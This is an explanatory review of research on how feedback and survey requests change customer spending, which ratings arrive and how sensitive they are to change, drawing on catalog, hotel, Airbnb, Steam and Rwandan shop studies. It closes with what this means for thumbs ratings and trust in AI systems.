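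Anderson and colleagues then examined real data from a catalog company that sold goods similar to books and CDs. Between 1997 and 1999, the company ran 29 telephone surveys of 17 questions each, mostly about satisfaction but also about future purchases. For each survey, it listed customers whose most recent purchase was 30 to 120 days earlier and called some of them at random. Of the 19,733 customers in the researchers' sample, 970 answered a survey. Respondents bought an average of 0.61 times a year, compared with 0.47 for the others.

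To correct for this difference, the researchers used each customer's full purchase history to estimate how often they tended to buy, then checked whether customers who answered the survey went on to buy more or less than their history predicted. They also added an equation for who agrees to answer when called, which lets frequent buyers and big spenders respond at different rates from other people.

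| What the model corrects for | Purchase frequency | Spending per order | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither difference | +15% | +7% | +23% |
| Each customer's buying habits | −17.5% | −4% | −21% |
| Buying habits and who agrees to answer | −17% | −5% | −21% |

The apparent 15% rise in purchase frequency becomes a 17% fall, almost entirely because the analysis accounts for buying habits. Modeling who agrees to answer changes the estimate very little. Among the customers called, frequent buyers were slightly less likely to respond. Those who answered looked like good customers largely because the company had called recent buyers.

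The corrected figure depends on the assumption that a request affects only the people who answer it, so the model treats a customer who hung up on the interviewer like one who was never called. The researchers could not check this assumption because the company kept no usable record of whom it had called. If the company called few people, as the researchers thought likely, customers who hung up would barely affect the estimate for those who answered. But the results would still leave out any harm the call did to the customers who hung up.

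The model also assumes that a customer's taste for the company's products stays the same over the years. New customers often place a few orders and then lose interest. If the company surveyed them just before that happened, the model's estimate of the survey's effect could include a decline that was coming anyway. Purchase frequency fell by 19% among people who had been customers for less than four months and by only 3% among the rest, which is the pattern such a decline would produce. The catalog data are therefore better evidence that the 15% rise was an illusion than that surveys reduce sales by 17%.

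### Random requests and the effect of answering

Researchers can randomly choose which customers to ask to take a survey, but they can't force them to answer. Karaman (2026), in *The asymmetric effects of posting an online review on future spending*, studied a company that had randomly asked some of its customers to post an online review. Being asked made customers more likely to post, and posting reduced the average amount they later spent on the brand.

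The earlier paper *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) describes one way such a random request can arise. A hotel group surveyed its guests privately and then invited a random fraction of those who responded to write a public review. The company knows how satisfied guests are before it makes the request, so a researcher can compare guests who gave the same private score and differ only in whether the company asked them for a review.

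Here the random request serves as an instrument, meaning that it changes how many people post a review but doesn't otherwise affect what they spend. The calculation is the same one used earlier to derive the effect of answering from the effect of being asked. Suppose a hotel group asks 10,000 guests for a review and doesn't ask another 10,000.

| Guests | Posted a review | Average spending over the next year |
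|---|---|---|
| Asked | 20% | $194 |
| Not asked | 5% | $200 |

1. Subtract average spending: $194 − $200 = −$6. This is the effect of being asked.
2. Subtract the shares who posted: 20% − 5% = 15%. These 1,500 people posted because the company asked them.
3. Divide: −$6 / 0.15 = −$40. This is the estimated effect of posting on those 1,500 people.

In the notation from earlier, where Z is the request, A the answer and Y the later behavior, the ratio is:

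effect of answering = (mean Y when Z = 1 − mean Y when Z = 0) / (share with A = 1 when Z = 1 − share with A = 1 when Z = 0)

The guests who were asked spent $60,000 less in total than the others, or $40 for each of the 1,500. In 1994 the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist set out the conditions under which such a ratio measures an average effect. The ratio does not measure the effect on guests who would have posted without being asked, or on those who would not have posted even if asked.

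The ratio also assumes that the request doesn't put off anyone who would have posted without it. As in the earlier example of returning users, it is wrong if the request affects people who ignore it. Here, 8,000 of the guests who were asked posted nothing. If the request irritated them a little and they spent an average of $5 less each, that would account for $40,000 of the missing $60,000, leaving $20,000 for the 1,500 who posted, or about $13 each. The ratio would still give $40, three times too much. If the irritated guests spent $7.50 less each, that would explain the entire loss, and posting a review would have had no effect.

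The error can be large because so many people ignore requests:

error in the ratio = effect on each person who ignores the request × (people who ignore it / people who answer because of it)

In the hotel example the multiplier is about 5. If only 2% of people answered, and nobody answered unasked, it would be 49.

In the software experiment, invited users spent an average of $1.41, whether or not they answered, which was $1.24 more than users who were never invited. Only 2.2% of the invited users answered, so dividing the difference by the response rate implies that answering raised spending by about $56 a person. Yet the people who answered spent less than $8 on average in total. Either the invitation affected many people who ignored it, or the invited and uninvited users already differed, and the $56 estimate is useless in both cases. The rule about opened emails makes the second explanation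 likely.

Karaman found that review requests lowered average spending among the customers who received them. That finding doesn't depend on the instrument's assumption that requests affect spending only through posting, but attributing the whole loss to posting does. The loss could also come from irritation among people who ignored the request, or from both.

The loss was concentrated among less satisfied customers. Posting a review made no difference to later spending among the most satisfied customers, however loyal they were. Dissatisfied customers spent less after posting. Among the most loyal customers, spending fell after posting if their satisfaction score was anything less than perfect, even when the review was positive, and the drop extended to the company's other brands. Writing about a disappointing stay may make a guest remember it better, but unhappy guests may also be the ones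 who most resent being asked for a favor. The ratio is consistent with either explanation.

### Separating the question from the improvements

Companies usually ask for feedback to improve something, so if customers then spend more, the improvement may be the reason. *Call Me Maybe* (Kaul, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of asking from the effect of improving in a two-year field experiment in Rwanda with 274 small shops and service businesses that had no formal way of collecting feedback.

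The researchers randomly chose half of the businesses to start asking customers for feedback. At those businesses, they also randomly chose which customers the owners would contact, selecting 70% at some businesses and 30% at others. For a year, the owners asked these customers to rate their experience and suggest improvements. All the businesses, including those in the control group, received a smartphone, an app for storing customers' contact details and regular visits from a support worker, so the equipment cannot explain the differences between them.

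This produced three groups of customers, whose quarterly spending at the business they were surveyed about was as follows, in Rwandan francs (1,000 francs were worth about one dollar):

| Customers | Did the business collect feedback? | Did it ask them? | Quarterly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | Yes | Yes | 23,576 |
| Not asked | Yes | No | 18,555 |
| Control | No | No | 10,457 |

Customers who were asked for feedback and customers who weren't shopped at the same businesses and saw the same improvements, so the difference in their spending is the effect of being asked. Those who were asked spent about 5,000 francs (27%) more because they visited more often, while spending about the same amount per visit. Customers who weren't asked spent about 8,100 francs (77%) more than the control group, which is the effect of whatever the businesses changed. Owners who collected feedback were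 much more likely to make the kinds of changes customers had requested, such as adding products or adjusting opening hours, and no more likely to make other changes.

Customers who were asked showed a 125% increase over the control group, but people who were never asked anything also showed more than half of that increase. If the researchers had compared only the asked customers with the control group, they might have credited the questions with the whole increase.

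The sizes of these differences are less certain than the study's design suggests. Customers reported their spending to an interviewer, and the figures leave out those who could not remember the business even after hearing its name, location, owner and type of product. Every customer the owners had been contacting could remember it, compared with only 83% of the unasked customers and 60% of the control group. People who have forgotten a business probably spend little there, so leaving them out probably makes the differences look smaller. But a year of calls from the owner may have led people to remember, or report, more purchases than they made.

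The 77% figure may also reflect differences between the two sets of customers that were unrelated to any improvement. The researchers drew their interviewees from the customers listed in the app, and businesses that collected feedback ended up with about 33 customers there, compared with 21 for the control businesses. The 27% figure does not have this problem, because the researchers randomly divided the customers within each business.

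The effect of being asked may also depend on whether the business acts on the answers. Kaul and colleagues scored how closely each owner's changes matched the feedback. Their estimates imply that at a business with a score of zero, customers who were asked spent no more than customers who weren't. The extra spending appeared where owners had acted on the feedback. This is only suggestive, because the estimates are imprecise and the owners chose whether to act. Being asked helped people remember the business whether or not the owner changed anything.

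### What carries over to a one-tap rating

The way each study formed its comparison explains part of the conflict between them.

| Study | Who was compared | Later behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Dholakia and Morwitz | People who answered and people never asked | More accounts, fewer departures |
| *The Impact of Survey Participation on Subsequent Customer Behavior* | Surveyed and unsurveyed customers | More purchases and spending |
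| Dholakia and colleagues | People who answered and people never asked | A later next visit, then earlier ones |
| Anderson and colleagues | People who answered and their own past buying | 17% fewer purchases |
| Karaman | Customers randomly asked or not asked for a public review | Lower average spending |
| Kaul and colleagues | Customers of the same businesses, randomly asked or not asked | 27% higher spending |

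Studies that compare people who answered a survey with people who were never asked tend to find gains in later use or spending. They could find these gains even if surveys had no effect, because good customers may be more willing to answer. The last two studies in the table made a better comparison by choosing at random whom to ask, and one found a loss and the other a gain.

Both results can be right because the two requests had little in common. In Rwanda, a shop owner contacted customers privately for a year and could apologize for a bad purchase and fix the problem. The contact also reminded people that the shop existed. The customers in Karaman's study were asked to write something in public for the company's benefit. Neither request is much like a thumbs-up button that appears for a few seconds.

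The large gains are the least likely to carry over to rating requests in AI products. An on-screen question reaches people already using the product, so unlike an emailed survey, it can't bring them back by reminding them of it. A 17-question phone call or a personal message from a shopkeeper may suggest that the business cares about its customers. An automatic question with a row of icons takes the company no effort, so it is less likely to give that impression. Most users who tap a thumb will also never learn whether anyone acted on their rating, and in Rwanda, asking customers for feedback seemed to do little for their spending when they didn't learn this.

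Customers at the oil-change shops delayed their next visit because they believed a thorough service would last longer. A good session with a coding assistant doesn't give people a similar reason to wait before using it again. Studies of AI products still need to follow users long enough to see whether an early effect reverses. When a product is sold by subscription, spending may not change for months, so how often people use it and whether they cancel are better outcomes to track.

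The request for praise resembles the comment box that some products open after a thumbs-up. The portrait-studio result suggests that inviting satisfied users to describe what they liked could slightly raise later use. It doesn't show that the rating itself would, because both groups of callers answered the same rating questions.

The difference in how surveys affect satisfied and dissatisfied customers is more likely to apply to a one-tap rating. In Anderson and colleagues' summary of the financial study, satisfied customers bought more if they had answered the survey, and dissatisfied customers bought less. Karaman found harm among dissatisfied customers and no benefit among the most satisfied. The attitude-accessibility explanation discussed earlier also predicts opposite effects in the two groups. The effect should be smaller for a tap, which takes much less thought than a written review.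 But a product that asks for a rating right after a failed task is asking the people most likely to react badly.

Frequent rating requests may also change how people use the product between requests. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), shoppers who knew they would be surveyed about a service judged it more harshly. Users who see the same question several times a week may come to expect it and start looking for faults before it appears.

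For most products, the users who ignore a rating request will matter more than those who answer it. If 5% of users tap a rating, 19 ignore the request for each one who answers. If the request made those 19 users 0.1 percentage points less likely to return, that would cancel a gain of 1.9 points among the users who answered.

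## How requests change which ratings arrive

Most users ignore feedback requests, so the ratings a company receives depend on which users respond. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each have one conversation with an AI assistant, and 700 of them are satisfied. If the screen has only a thumbs button, 2% of the satisfied users and 6% of the dissatisfied ones rate their conversation. If the assistant asks everyone for a rating, 20% of the satisfied users and 15% of the dissatisfied ones give one.

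| | Favorable ratings | Unfavorable ratings | Favorable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| Request | 140 | 45 | 76% |

The score rises by 32 points although the assistant is the same. The true share is 70%. The first score is far too low because dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate without being asked, and the second is a little too high because satisfied users are somewhat more likely to answer a request.

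The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of favorable ratings for each unfavorable one:

odds of a favorable rating = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (share of satisfied users who rate / share of dissatisfied users who rate)

There are 2.33 satisfied users for each dissatisfied one. Without a request, the odds that a rating comes from a satisfied user are 2.33 × 2/6 = 0.78. With a request, they are 2.33 × 20/15 = 3.11, which is four times as high.

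The low score without a request is realistic for AI products. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that users leave feedback on AI systems far more often because something went wrong than because something delighted them. It cites one deployed system whose quality was 34% according to its ratings, but an estimated 83% after correcting for who had rated. If both figures are right, bad responses were about nine times as likely as good ones to receive a rating. Most of the evidence on what happens when a company starts asking for ratings comes from hotels, shops and games.

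### Requests and representativeness

A company usually can't tell how representative its ratings are, because it doesn't know what the people who gave none thought. The hotel group in Karaman's 2021 study, described earlier, did know, because it had private scores from all 389,789 guests. It asked a random quarter of them for a public review. The study's estimates imply these posting rates:

| Private score out of 10 | Posted without a request | Posted after a request | Increase |
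|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% | About 40-fold |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% | About 160-fold |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | About 100-fold |

Whether or not the hotel asked, guests with strong opinions were more likely to post than guests with middling ones. But the request had its largest proportional effect on guests with middling opinions, who almost never post on their own. When the hotel didn't ask, guests who gave a 1 were more than six times as likely to post as guests who gave a 7, but when it did ask, they were only 1.6 times as likely.

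Karaman measured how far the reviewers' private scores differed from those of all the guests with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

divergence = sum over all scores of (share of guests with that score) × ln(share of guests with that score / share of reviewers with that score)

A value of zero means the two distributions are identical. In the invented example, the divergence is 0.14 without a request and 0.008 with one. At the hotel group, it was 0.078 among guests who posted without a request and 0.016 among those who posted after one. Requests therefore made the reviews much more representative.

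Review requests did not make the average more accurate. A typical hotel's guests gave it an average of 4.41 out of 5 in private. The study predicts a public average of 4.51 if the hotel asked every guest for a review and 4.49 if it asked none. Both are too high because delighted guests are common and more likely to post than guests with middling opinions. A company that tracked only its average rating would not have noticed that the requests made its reviews more representative.

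These results describe guests who had already answered one survey, only about 2% of the people the group invited to take it. The study can't show whether the reviews also represented the other 98%. Having just agreed to one request may also have made guests more willing to agree to another, which would help explain why roughly half did.

The requests may also have moved complaints from one website to another. Before asking guests everywhere, the group tried the requests for a week at about 250 randomly chosen hotels. Over about four months, one-star reviews on TripAdvisor, an independent travel site, fell by 48% at the American hotels in this trial relative to the group's other American hotels. Karaman found no clear change at any other star level. The 48% estimate is imprecise and surprisingly large for one week of requests. If it is right, complaints can fall on one site because a company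 has started collecting them on another.

### Paying for reviews

Efforts to collect more ratings can also lower the average. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2023) analyzes an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest had not reviewed a stay after eight or nine days, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing a review. Because guests in both groups got a reminder, the experiment measures the effect of the coupon, not the request.

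The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. If it did not change the ratings of guests who would have left a review anyway, the additional reviews averaged about 4.28. These additional reviewers had not been unusually harsh in the past, so their lower ratings probably reflect less satisfying stays that would otherwise not have been reviewed. But Fradkin and Holtz found that guests who had complained to Airbnb about a stay remained less likely than other guests to review it, so many of the worst stays still went unreviewed.

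The additional reviews did not increase the number of nights booked or the revenue from them. Guests who later stayed at these listings used Airbnb slightly less afterward, which suggests that they were, if anything, less happy with what they had booked. One reason may be that reviews written for a coupon were less informative. Among reviews with the same number of stars, these described worse stays on average.

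The effect of collecting more ratings depends on who was already giving them. In the invented example, most of the people who volunteer ratings are unhappy, and a request raises the score. Where satisfied people are more likely to volunteer, as earlier research found on Airbnb and similar marketplaces, hearing from more people should lower the score.

Requests can also bring in the fewest reviews for the products a company knows least about. *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter* (Choi, Kim and Seo, 2026) studied a South Korean clothing retailer that texted customers to ask for reviews until it used up its monthly allotment of messages. Customers whose orders arrived after that got no text, so the researchers could compare the two groups. The texts raised the number of reviews on average but had almost no effect for products that had no reviews yet. The researchers attribute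 this to a reluctance to write the first review. This reluctance may not apply to private thumbs ratings, since AI users don't usually see whether anyone else has rated.

### Crowding out

Requests add ratings, but they can also reduce the number that people volunteer, an effect called crowding out. *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found crowding out on TripAdvisor, which offers hotels a tool for emailing review requests to guests after their stay. According to Wang (2026), the team used more than 700,000 reviews of over 500 hotels. They compared each hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor with its reviews on Expedia, which had no such tool, before and after the hotel started sending requests.

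Total reviews rose by 34.3% and the average rating by 0.151 stars, but volunteered reviews fell by 15.5%. A hotel that would have received 100 volunteered reviews therefore received about 84, plus about 50 solicited ones. The remaining volunteered reviews were about as long and as favorable as before, so the higher average came mainly from the solicited reviews.

Solicited reviews were also less specific. Guests who volunteered reviews wrote more about internet speed, breakfast and parking, while those the hotel had asked wrote more about "exceptional quality" and polite staff. Delay can't explain this difference. People often describe events more abstractly as time passes, but the solicited reviews tended to come sooner. Gao and colleagues found that guests posted 84% of them in the same month as the stay, compared with 70% of volunteered reviews.

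Crowding out can happen in two ways. In substitution, someone who would have written a review anyway uses the link in the email, so a review that would have been unsolicited becomes a solicited one. In motivational crowding out, the request makes people less willing to write at all. Someone who reviews hotels to help other travelers may lose interest on seeing that the hotel is collecting reviews for its own benefit. According to HKUST (2025), a summary from Wang's university, TripAdvisor requires hotels to disclose which reviews they solicited, so regular reviewers can see that a hotel is collecting them.

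To test whether volunteer reviewers had lost motivation or only switched to the email link, Gao and colleagues looked at people who had volunteered reviews before the requests began and counted all their later reviews, solicited or not. Switching alone would have left the total unchanged, but it fell by about 30%, which suggests a loss of motivation. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the total fell by only about 8% when the team instead looked at anyone whose reviews were mostly volunteered. The hotels also chose whether to send requests, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide.

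Requests do not always crowd out volunteers. In *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, Askalidis and Malthouse (2016) studied four large online retailers that began emailing customers to ask for reviews. The emails brought in new reviewers "without disturbing the population that is already reviewing". The solicited reviews were more favorable than the volunteered ones, as on TripAdvisor.

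Motivational crowding out is probably weaker for AI products, because a thumbs rating goes only to the company and not to other customers whom it might help. Substitution seems more likely. A user who knows they will be asked for a rating at the end of the session may not bother to click thumbs-down on a bad answer partway through. The company would then get one rating of the whole session instead of a rating that shows which answer was bad.

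### Steam's three-hour threshold

A company that monitors a product also needs to know whether the product's rating still moves when opinion changes. The most detailed evidence comes from Steam, Valve's store for PC games. Players on Steam either recommend a game or don't, and each review shows how long its author had played. On October 30, 2019, Valve began asking players to review games they had recently played. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies how these requests affected the ratings, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games.

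Valve doesn't say when the request appears, so the team worked it out from the reviews. After the launch, the data contain 2,316 reviews written in the minute before players reached three hours and 11,163 written in the minute after. Before the launch, the two numbers were almost equal. Reviews written in the half hour after the three-hour mark outnumbered those written in the half hour before it by 4.25 to one. There were smaller jumps at 10 and 30 hours.

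Players with just under three hours of playtime are probably much like those with just over three, except that the second group may have seen the request. Comparing the two groups before and after the launch separates the effect of the request from other changes on Steam. But the study compares groups of reviews, so it can't show whether the request changed what any one player would have said.

Of the additional reviews, 96.4% were positive, compared with 85.9% of reviews just below the threshold. Players who disliked a game enough to quit within three hours never saw the request. Among games with enough reviews in both periods, positive reviews per day rose 2.8-fold, while negative reviews rose only 1.25-fold. The request multiplied the odds that a review was positive by about 2.3 on average, a smaller change than in the invented example but in the same direction.

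The ranking of games changed little at first. With 50 randomly chosen reviews for each of 1,066 games, the correlation between players' and critics' rankings was 0.42 before the launch and 0.41 after. The correlation was lower by 2021 and 2022, but the study can't show whether the requests caused the drop.

The rating's movement over time changed much more. The team used reviews from people with less than two hours of play as a reference because they had not reached the threshold. Pass-through is the share of a month's change in this reference score that appears in another group's score. If pass-through is 0.73 and the reference score falls by 10 points, the other group's score falls by 7.3 points on average.

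| Playing time when reviewed | Pass-through before the launch | Pass-through after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 hours, below the threshold | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 4 hours, above the threshold | 0.73 | 0.18 |

After the launch, the same 10-point fall therefore moved the score by only 1.8 points for players just above the threshold. The gap between the groups opened when the requests began. The team repeated the comparison at other playing times between 2 and 12 hours and found no similar change, including at 10 hours, where a later request added far fewer reviews.

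### Scores near the ceiling

Pass-through fell for two reasons, which contributed about equally. One is arithmetic. A score that is already close to 100% moves less when opinion changes. If a product receives L favorable and V unfavorable ratings, its score is R = L / (L + V). Chen and colleagues measure the balance of opinion by the natural logarithm of the odds, x = ln(L / V). For a small change in x, the change in the score is:

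change in R = R(1 − R) × change in x

R(1 − R) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at a score of 80% and 0.96 × 0.04 ≈ 0.038 at 96%. So the same small shift in opinion moves the higher score only about a quarter as far.

Larger shifts follow the same pattern. A product with a score of 80% has four favorable ratings for each unfavorable one. If unfavorable ratings double, the ratio becomes two to one and the score falls 13 points, to 67%. At 96%, the ratio is 24 to one. Doubling the unfavorable ratings makes it 12 to one, and the score falls only 4 points, to 92%.

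The other reason is that the additional reviews responded less to changes in opinion. In months when the reference group was unusually unhappy with a game, the log odds of a positive review fell about half as much among the additional reviews as among reviews just below the threshold. This estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about a fifth as much to just as much. One possible explanation is that people volunteer a review because something has just changed, while people answering a request say whether they like the game in general.

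### Information and alarms

A score can move less and still contain as much information. For the same warming, a Fahrenheit thermometer moves through more degrees than a Celsius one. Chen and colleagues distinguish what a stream of ratings "knows" from what a fixed display "shows". The first is how well someone with all the ratings could tell a real change from random variation. The second is what a reader learns from a rule that stays the same, such as a label that changes when the score drops below 80%.

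The distinction between sensitivity and criterion comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people and diagnostic tests separate a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates the two, and the criterion is how much evidence it takes to trigger a response. If smoke no longer sets off a smoke detector, the sensor may have failed, or someone may have set it to require more smoke.

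On Steam, the requests had a clearer effect on what was displayed than on how informative the reviews were overall. When the team drew 20 reviews from each group, the correlation with the reference score before the launch was 0.27 above the threshold and 0.28 below it. Afterward it was 0.08 above and 0.18 below. Each review above the threshold had become less informative, but there were many more of them, which reduced random variation. With all the reviews included, the correlation fell by only 0.03 more above the threshold than below it, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a difference of up to 0.13, about a third of the original correlation, so they do not prove that the reviews as a whole remained as informative.

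Fixed rules responded to downturns much less often. Steam's labels change at set percentages, such as 80% and 95%. The team defined a downturn as a month when the reference score was at least 10 points below its recent level. The label boundaries registered 42% of downturns before the launch and 12% after when applied to reviews just above the threshold. For reviews just below it, the figures were 47% and 41%. Only 32 downturns occurred after the launch, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

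A simple alarm that goes off when a game's public score falls by five points also became less sensitive. Before the launch, it would have caught 34% of downturns and gone off in 8% of calm months. Afterward, it would have caught 5% and gone off in 1%. The later downturns were milder, which explains some of this change. To isolate the effect of the requests, the team removed the additional reviews from the later months and recalculated the public label. The recalculated label fell in 13% to 30% of downturns, depending on how the team removed the reviews, compared with 9% for the actual label. It also gave more false alarms.

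Lowering the threshold recovers some of the lost detections but causes more false alarms. A rule that goes off in 10% of calm months would catch 27% of downturns after the launch, compared with 38% before.

Some kinds of failure still showed up in the reviews. The team found 143 failures that developers had acknowledged, such as outages or lost progress. Around these failures, the positive share of all reviews fell by 1.0 percentage point before the launch and 2.9 points after it, relative to quiet periods for the same games. Negative reviews rose by about a quarter in both periods. Positive reviews also rose before the launch, partly offsetting the negative ones, but hardly changed after it. Only 25 of the later failures had enough reviews to analyze, so the larger fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that requests hid the failures.

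The reference score did not fall at these failures, so the drop in pass-through from 0.73 to 0.18 shows that the rating stopped following new players' opinions, not that it failed to reflect a broken game.

### When an AI model gets worse

Chen and colleagues expect the same pattern in feedback buttons on AI assistants, but they have no data from AI products. The following is an inference from product reviews, illustrated with invented numbers.

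Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations a week and 900 of them satisfy the user. An update then makes the model worse, and the number of dissatisfied users rises from 100 to 200 a week. Users submit ratings at the same rates as in the opening example. The company's dashboard raises an alarm when the share of favorable ratings falls by at least 10 percentage points from one week to the next.

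| | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the update | 18 up, 6 down | 180 up, 15 down |
| Ratings after the update | 16 up, 12 down | 160 up, 30 down |
| Favorable share | 75%, then 57% | 92%, then 84% |
| Chance that the alarm goes off after the update | About 70% | About 30% |
| Chance that it goes off in a week with no change | About 20% | Almost zero |

Once the company sends requests, the alarm probably misses the decline, even though the company has about seven times as many ratings. If the alarm were set at 5 points instead of 10, it would catch the decline about 80% of the time and go off falsely in about 3% of ordinary weeks, both better than the original alarm. The improvement on Steam was much smaller, partly because the additional reviews there were less responsive than the others, whereas this example treats all ratings as equally informative.

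The week a company introduces a request is especially risky. If it released the worse model that same week, the favorable share would rise from 75% to 84%, and the dashboard would show an improvement.

Judging by the failures on Steam, requests are less likely to hide a sudden failure that makes many users complain. A slow decline may be harder to see, particularly if users respond by giving less praise or leaving before the request appears.

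Chen and colleagues suggest testing displays that use all ratings to show the level of satisfaction and only volunteered ratings to detect changes in it. Requests could make those changes harder to detect by crowding out volunteered ratings. If requests reduced volunteered ratings by 15.5%, as they did on TripAdvisor, the 12 thumbs-down ratings that followed the bad update would fall to about 10.

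## How giving feedback changes users' view of an AI system and their later ratings

A user has to judge a product to answer a feedback request, and making that judgment may change their opinion of the product and their later ratings. In most experiments that test this with AI systems, people corrected the system's mistakes, which takes more effort than tapping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### Correcting a face detector

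*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested whether giving feedback changes how much people trust an AI system. The researchers showed 153 online workers 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, and said that an AI system had drawn a box around each human face it found. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes themselves and put mistakes in 18 of the photographs, either by leaving a face unboxed or by boxing something else.

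Seventy-eight participants corrected the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections after each round, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly updated. The other 75 marked each photograph as right or wrong but could not change the boxes, and the researchers told them only that their answers would go to the research team at the end. Neither group's input affected the system.

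The researchers also varied when the mistakes appeared. Some participants saw accuracy rise from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and some saw a constant 80%. After each round, everyone estimated how accurate the system had been. At the end, they used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably".

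People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of accuracy and reported less trust than people who only marked the photographs. Both gaps are about 0.45 in d, the standardized difference used earlier. The average effect of questions on behavior outside the laboratory is much smaller, probably below 0.1, but an opinion reported minutes after a task is probably easier to shift than behavior weeks later.

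Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who made corrections trusted the system less, regardless of whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The researchers had expected the effect to depend on whether the system improved. Earlier studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader more when the leader considers their input and less when the leader ignores it.

The comparison group marked photographs as right or wrong, much like a user who taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every answer. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding corrections to ratings. It cannot show how rating differs from giving no feedback, because if rating also lowered trust, it would have done so in both groups.

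### Correction and the promise of improvement

The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed would happen to their feedback. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these differences in an experiment with 107 participants, holding accuracy at 80%. Some participants corrected the boxes and others only marked the photographs. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would update from their feedback and the rest that the research team would use it for quality control.

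Telling people that the system would update made no detectable difference to perceived accuracy or trust. Those who were told this may not have fully believed it, since their average rating for the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" was only 4.71 out of 7.

In the new analysis, correcting the boxes had no statistically significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that giving feedback lowered both when there was an objectively correct answer, which would match the 2020 results. For perceived accuracy, the researchers report p = 0.050, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if correction had no effect. Results usually count as significant when p is below 0.05. Their test statistic implies a slightly higher value, about 0.057.

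Correction affected one measure, perceived change. People who had corrected the boxes judged the system's change over the three rounds more negatively than people who had only marked the photographs (p just below 0.05). In 2020, by contrast, correction affected perceived accuracy and trust but had no significant effect on perceived change.

The p-values are so close to the threshold that it matters little which measure reached significance. The gap in perceived accuracy corresponds to a d of about 0.38, not much smaller than in 2020, and was less certain mainly because there were fewer participants. But it does not independently confirm the 2020 result, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused data from that experiment for two of the four groups.

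### A task with more room for opinion

The 2026 paper also includes two experiments with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program listed the five words that most influenced each choice. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the program was right 80% of the time.

The researchers compared three levels of feedback. One group believed it was only checking the program's output for the research team. A second group corrected the program's choice of subject and rated how relevant the five words were. A third did the same and also edited the list of words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the program would update based on their feedback.

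One experiment had 144 online workers, who all read the passages in the same order. The other had 94 computer science students and varied the order. The level of feedback had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy or trust in either experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Perceived accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower after correction (p < 0.01) | Lower after correction (p < 0.01) |
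| Faces, 2026 | 107 | No significant difference (p ≈ 0.057) | No significant difference |
| Text, online workers | 144 | No significant difference (p = 0.39) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| Text, students | 94 | No significant difference (p = 0.42) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |

These results do not rule out an effect as large as the one in the 2020 experiment. If the researchers split participants evenly, each group had about 48 people in the first text experiment and 31 in the second. With groups of that size, a true gap of 0.45 would reach significance only about 60% of the time in the first experiment and about 40% in the second.

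### Opinions that drift

In all three of the 2026 experiments, participants thought the system's accuracy was changing when it was not. Between the first and third rounds, their estimates of its accuracy fell for faces and rose for text, whatever kind of feedback they gave.

A company that repeatedly asks the same users for ratings could see a similar drift and mistake it for a change in its model. The company could not easily correct for the drift in advance, because its direction differed between the two tasks.

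The experiments can't show whether asking people for their opinion caused the drift. Every participant estimated the system's accuracy after every round, so there was no unmeasured group for comparison. Even the group meant to give no feedback reviewed the system's choices and rated its words. Practice with the task might have changed people's opinions just as much. Waiting until after the third round to ask some participants for their opinion would have helped to separate these explanations.

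### Why correcting mistakes might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember. A participant can quickly confirm a correct answer but has to look closely at a wrong one to repair it. If confirming takes 3 seconds and repairing takes 12, a participant who sees 72 photographs the system got right and 18 it got wrong spends 216 seconds on each group. Mistakes then take up half the time but only a fifth of the photographs. Someone who judges the system by what comes to mind will think it less accurate than it is.

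This explanation fits the finding that it made no difference whether people expected the system to update, because they did the same work either way. But the researchers did not measure what participants remembered, and they note that people may have found the corrections a nuisance. Giving people equally tedious work on photographs the system got right could test this. That work should also lower trust if annoyance is the cause, but not if memory for mistakes is.

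Honeycutt and colleagues explain the lack of such an effect in the text experiments by distinguishing between objective and subjective feedback. A face is either inside the box or not, so fixing the boxes feels like cleaning up after a faulty system. Which five words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the program to think as you do. They cite a 2018 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

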